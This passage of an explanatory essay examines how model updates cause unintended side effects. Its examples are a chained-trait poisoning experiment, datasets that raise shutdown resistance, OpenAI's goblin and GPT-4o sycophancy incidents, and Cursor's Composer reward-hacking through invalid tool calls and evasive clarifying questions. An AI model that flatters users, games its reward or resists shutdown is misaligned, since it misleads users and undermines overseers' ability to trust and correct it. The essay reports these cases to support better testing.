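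They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b to predict this text, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first habit, such as rubber-duck science. Across three characters and two models, the second habit then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It appeared in none after either stage of training alone. Each zero comes from 100 answers to ten questions, so by the calculation above the true rates could be as high as 3%, or higher if answers to the same question tend to be similar.

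Tests between the two stages would have found almost nothing, because the models showed neither habit and Qwen's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most 2.2 points. Other kinds of fine-tuning would not have revealed much either. Qwen discouraged friendships in 4% of answers when it learned to explain science like Mickey Mouse instead, and in 0% when it learned to explain it like a classroom teacher.

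The links also formed chains. The team added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a present for classmates. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, but after training on rubber-duck science, Qwen recommended whisky 64% of the time. For the other two characters, the equivalent rates were 71% and 100%.

As with steering, a link could work in only one direction. Training Qwen to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck at all, although the links for the other two characters worked both ways. The training answers about friendship were written in a plain style, which may have suppressed the duck's way of talking.

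The same fine-tuning data were harmless for one model and harmful for another, depending on each model's earlier training. Nobody could have predicted the difference from the question-and-answer data alone. If the medical assistant's original training text often portrays blunt doctors as arrogant, training the assistant to be direct about medicine might also make it arrogant.

No one knows how often such links form in practice. The documents about each character made up half of the text in the first stage. The instructions for writing them presented the two habits as an established pattern, whereas ordinary text is far less consistent.

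One test revealed the links before fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues used a system prompt to ask for the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of Qwen's answers on average. The same prompts did not have this effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. Unlearning the second habit before fine-tuning kept it from emerging, but researchers would have to know already which habit to remove.

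### Reading the training data

Developers can at least inspect their own data, but the survey about insecure code suggested that experts are bad at foreseeing such side effects. The 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues generated allow a larger test of this. In one of their search methods, which imitates evolution, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets and another turns each into examples. The search trains a small model on the examples, keeps the descriptions that produce the target behaviour without looking suspicious, and makes small changes to them for the next round. One resulting dataset contains everyday questions with no mention of distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when a user criticises it.

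Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the datasets and picked the likely side effect from a list of eight. For 20% of the datasets, all three missed the behaviour the search had aimed for. In a separate test without the list, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset, and for 19% of the datasets none of the guesses matched.

Many of these datasets turned out to cause several behaviours, so a guess marked wrong could still name a real side effect. This also affects the earlier comparison with human researchers, whose 63% depends heavily on what counts as correct.

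| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | Strong language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour on the list that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

About 67% of the datasets in the study made the small model more likely to resist being shut down, so under the first rule a participant who always predicted this would have beaten the average researcher. Most of the language model's extra correct answers under this rule were predictions of more resistance. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning on their data made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often met with stock refusals. The 86% therefore partly reflects knowledge of what fine-tuning tends to do rather than insight into the particular dataset.

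Every dataset in the study had at least one side effect, so the forecasters never had to decide whether there was one. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms they would raise on ordinary data. The forecasters also chose from a list of eight behaviours, which a developer doesn't have.

Still, the side effects depended less on the individual model than the rubber-duck experiment might suggest. When the team trained five other Llama and Qwen models, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. That share was 84% for datasets whose effect the GPT-5.6 models predicted correctly, but only 53% for those that all three missed. Perhaps the easily predicted effects come from associations that most models learn from similar web text, while the surprising ones depend more on a particular model's training history, but these results alone can't confirm that.

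### From forecasts to tests

Forecasts with these error rates can justify adding a test, but they are too unreliable to justify skipping one. The developer of the medical assistant could have a strong language model read the training answers and list likely side effects. Before training, the developer could also use a system prompt to ask the current model for direct medical answers, then check how its replies to other requests change. If its replies about tax returns start to sound arrogant, for example, the developer could add arrogance to the list.

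After training, the developer could use an automated comparison to look for changes that nobody listed. It should be run on non-medical prompts, including ones with matched cues, because on medical prompts it would mostly find the intended change. As in the cue tests, a control model would help separate the effects of the new answers from those of training itself.

If the search suggests a specific side effect, such as the assistant now assuming its users are professionals, the developer can count how often it occurs on several thousand new prompts. Reusing the old prompts would probably exaggerate the effect, because the search picked out this behaviour for looking unusual on them.

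## Reports from deployed systems

Developers also learn about side effects after release, when users complain or the company's monitoring shows a change. Their published accounts cover models that were trained for commercial use and are far larger than those in most laboratory experiments. These accounts are harder to interpret, though, because a company changes many things at once and seldom trains a second model for comparison.

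### Goblins in ChatGPT

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also rewarded this personality during reinforcement learning, but only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the training also affected users who had never chosen Nerdy.

The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few goblins and gremlins and asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 there was a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. Nerdy produced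 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

OpenAI also tracked the two words during training, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests the habit was less confined to that prompt than it looks.

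Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that a million responses contain 300 mentions of goblins, split as in ChatGPT, and that further training triples the rate everywhere.

| | Responses | Mentions before | Rate before | Mentions after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 200 | 0.8% | 600 | 2.4% |
| All others | 975,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 300 | 0.03% |

Nerdy accounts for two thirds of the mentions both before and after, so its share doesn't show that the habit has spread. Only the rate for all other responses shows this, rising from 0.01% to 0.03%.

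In the two-parameter illustration, adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies a rare behaviour's rate by a roughly fixed factor. Ordinary training there raised *a* and *b* equally, so at first the rate inside the slice would quadruple when the rate outside it doubled. The nearly equal rise here suggests the equivalent of a change almost entirely in the shared weight *a*. If so, most of the 78-fold gap didn't come from the training that OpenAI tracked. Some of it may come from the Nerdy prompt, which asks for playful language, or from earlier training. Some may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may well ask more often about fantasy games.

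To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to analyse answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with either word higher. Because the answers compared were to the same task, this wasn't just a result of some tasks leading to both more goblins and higher scores. But the comparison doesn't show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Such a reward would favour playful answers, which may have been more likely to mention goblins.

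OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model wrote more such answers. OpenAI used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit further. A mild preference can grow quickly this way. Suppose 1% of answers mention a goblin, those answers are 1.5 times as likely as others to enter the next round of training data, and each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on. After five rounds, about 7% of answers would mention a goblin.

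Even if OpenAI had trained Nerdy as a separate adapter, this loop could have carried the goblins into the next main model through training data that included the adapter's answers.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. The figures above imply a fall of about two thirds, if Nerdy's users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate. The remaining third came from answers outside Nerdy, where the habit had already spread. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are excluded. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. A search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

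OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which names six creatures and then rules out all others "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction so that users can bring the goblins back, which means the instruction only hides a habit that is still in the weights.

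This is good evidence that a reward applied in one context can change behaviour in others. Unlike in many of the laboratory studies, nobody designed the training to produce that result. Those studies found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, but that doesn't prevent a new habit from spreading to other contexts. The evidence for what caused the rise is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a matching model without the Nerdy reward, and other differences between versions may explain part of it. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so even if a later model didn't mention goblins, it would be unclear which of the two changes had worked.

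The account also includes little information about how well the intended change worked. OpenAI wanted a nerdier style but measured how often the model mentioned goblins. If the playfulness itself spread to answers for other users, that would be a larger change than a few odd metaphors, and much harder to find by searching for a word.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

Unlike the goblin reward, which was aimed at one kind of input, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model for all ChatGPT users at once and gave it a trait OpenAI didn't want. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

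The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

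Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless individually can do this. Suppose that the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If w is the weight on feedback, the honest answer's overall advantage is

0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w.

At w = 0.2, honesty's advantage over flattery in training is 0.14. One change raises w to 0.3 and reduces the advantage to 0.06, so training still favours honesty. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.4 and reduces the advantage to −0.02, so training favours flattery. A team that tested either change alone would have found that training still favoured honesty.

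OpenAI did test the finished model, in several ways:

- Its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy.

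None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The user trial was a particularly poor check because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had also used as a reward. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their feedback will do well in a test based on the same feedback. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and decided to launch the update.

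The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, a change it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI does not explain directly in either post why it withdrew the whole update instead of correcting only the sycophancy, but the reason may lie in how it built the update. It had combined several training changes in a single new set of weights, so it could not switch off the sycophancy as it could have switched off an adapter, especially if the trait came from the combination. Correcting it in the weights would have taken more training, which might have had side effects. The old weights were ready, and people had already used them for some time. By going back to them, OpenAI presumably also removed whatever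 the update had improved.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model. The sycophancy tests will catch the same fault next time. The other two changes are more likely to catch a fault that nobody has thought to test for, such as mentioning goblins too often.

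### Two shorter entries from the release notes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a similar, smaller case. In June 2025 the company withdrew an update to o4-mini, a reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was intended to improve the length of the model's responses, but automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. OpenAI doesn't say in the entry what the flags were for or whether the lengths improved, but a change aimed at length apparently also affected what the responses contained.

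An OpenAI update from October 2025 is the closest of these to the medical assistant's problem. OpenAI had been using a router to send parts of conversations that showed signs of mental distress to slower reasoning models. In the update, it trained GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, to recognise these signs and respond better to them, which put the behaviour in that model's own weights. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Instant then did as well on these questions as the slower GPT-5 Thinking, and the router began sending them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model.

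The entry describes success on the slice but gives no results for other inputs. The change might leak to those inputs, so that the model treats a complaint about a bad day at work as a crisis and offers a helpline to someone who wanted help with an email. OpenAI may have tested for this, but the notes don't include a result.

### Cursor's frequent retraining

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models far more often. One of them, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the basic reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

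0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor released each new version to users and collected their reactions for the next training step, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly learned to leave out the unwanted ones.

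In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle they turn billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, update all the weights, and test for significant regressions before release. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. In a trial with users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

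Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward during training. The model calls tools to do things like read files. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Asking questions is often the right thing to do, so no single response would have looked wrong. The team noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

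Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, who in effect report them as bugs. This is plausible for code, where a user soon finds out that nothing has been edited, but less convincing for advice. Many users liked GPT-4o's flattery, and a patient may thank an assistant for a confident but wrong answer about a drug.

Frequent updates also make gradual losses harder to detect. At one version every five hours, a developer could release more than 30 in a week. If each lost a tenth of a point on some ability, too little to count as a significant regression, the total loss would be over three points. A developer who updates this often should therefore compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its immediate predecessor. Cursor's account covers only coding, but behaviour outside coding matters too, because Anthropic found broader misalignment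 in models that had learned to reward hack.

### How developers update their models in late 2026

Cursor's schedule is the exception. Jain said most other providers release a new model every few months, which was still roughly true in November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all release separate versions, and none is known to update the weights of its main chat model continually.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* sets out a policy that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and an updated model gets a new ID. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling method around the model can change, and these changes occasionally alter its behaviour slightly. Anyone who tests a model for side effects over several months therefore needs to repeat the old measurements, even if the ID is the same.

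OpenAI gives less notice in ChatGPT, where one name can cover several versions. In May 2026, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read but kept the name. It also releases separate models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November for professional use, and a version of Sol for everyday conversation followed on 23 November.

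SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, seems the most likely company to adopt continual updates, since it acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, claimed in early 2026 that Grok 4.20 improved every week through use. The source is weak, and the model came out as numbered test versions two weeks apart, so the claim may only mean that releases were frequent. In November SpaceXAI was preparing Grok 4.8, a newly trained model, for a limited first release, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. Even Cursor combines its rapid updates with larger named releases, such as Composer 2.5, which Chowdhry's *Cursor* (2026) described in May.

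Developers have good reasons to keep versions separate. Transformer points out that if a model's weights changed with every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training. Formal review also takes time, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before employees use it for practical work and again before public release.

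A developer who wants to confine a change can test a large, infrequent release thoroughly, but it combines many changes, so it is hard to tell which one caused a side effect. Side effects are easier to trace when releases are small and frequent, but each version gets less testing. On either schedule the developer can keep the old weights, and in the GPT-4o case returning to them ended the problem.

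### Updates that nobody writes about

These accounts can't show how often a change spreads to other inputs. Companies choose which incidents to publish, and they are more likely to write about faults they have fixed or that users have already noticed. The goblin fault met both conditions and was also funny. Cursor's posts also advertise its products, and both tricks they describe have a solution.

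An update that affects only the intended kind of input produces no such report of failure. In March 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant so that it would end fewer answers with teasers such as "If you want…", and the entry mentions no side effects. There may have been none, or OpenAI may have missed them or thought them too minor to report. Counting published failures therefore doesn't give a failure rate, because the total number of updates is unknown and the count of failures is incomplete.

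Outsiders can't check a company's explanations either, because they don't have the training data, the rewards or the intermediate versions of the model. A company could make its reports much more useful by deciding before each update what it will measure on the targeted inputs and on other inputs, then publishing the results for every update, including those where behaviour on other inputs didn't change.
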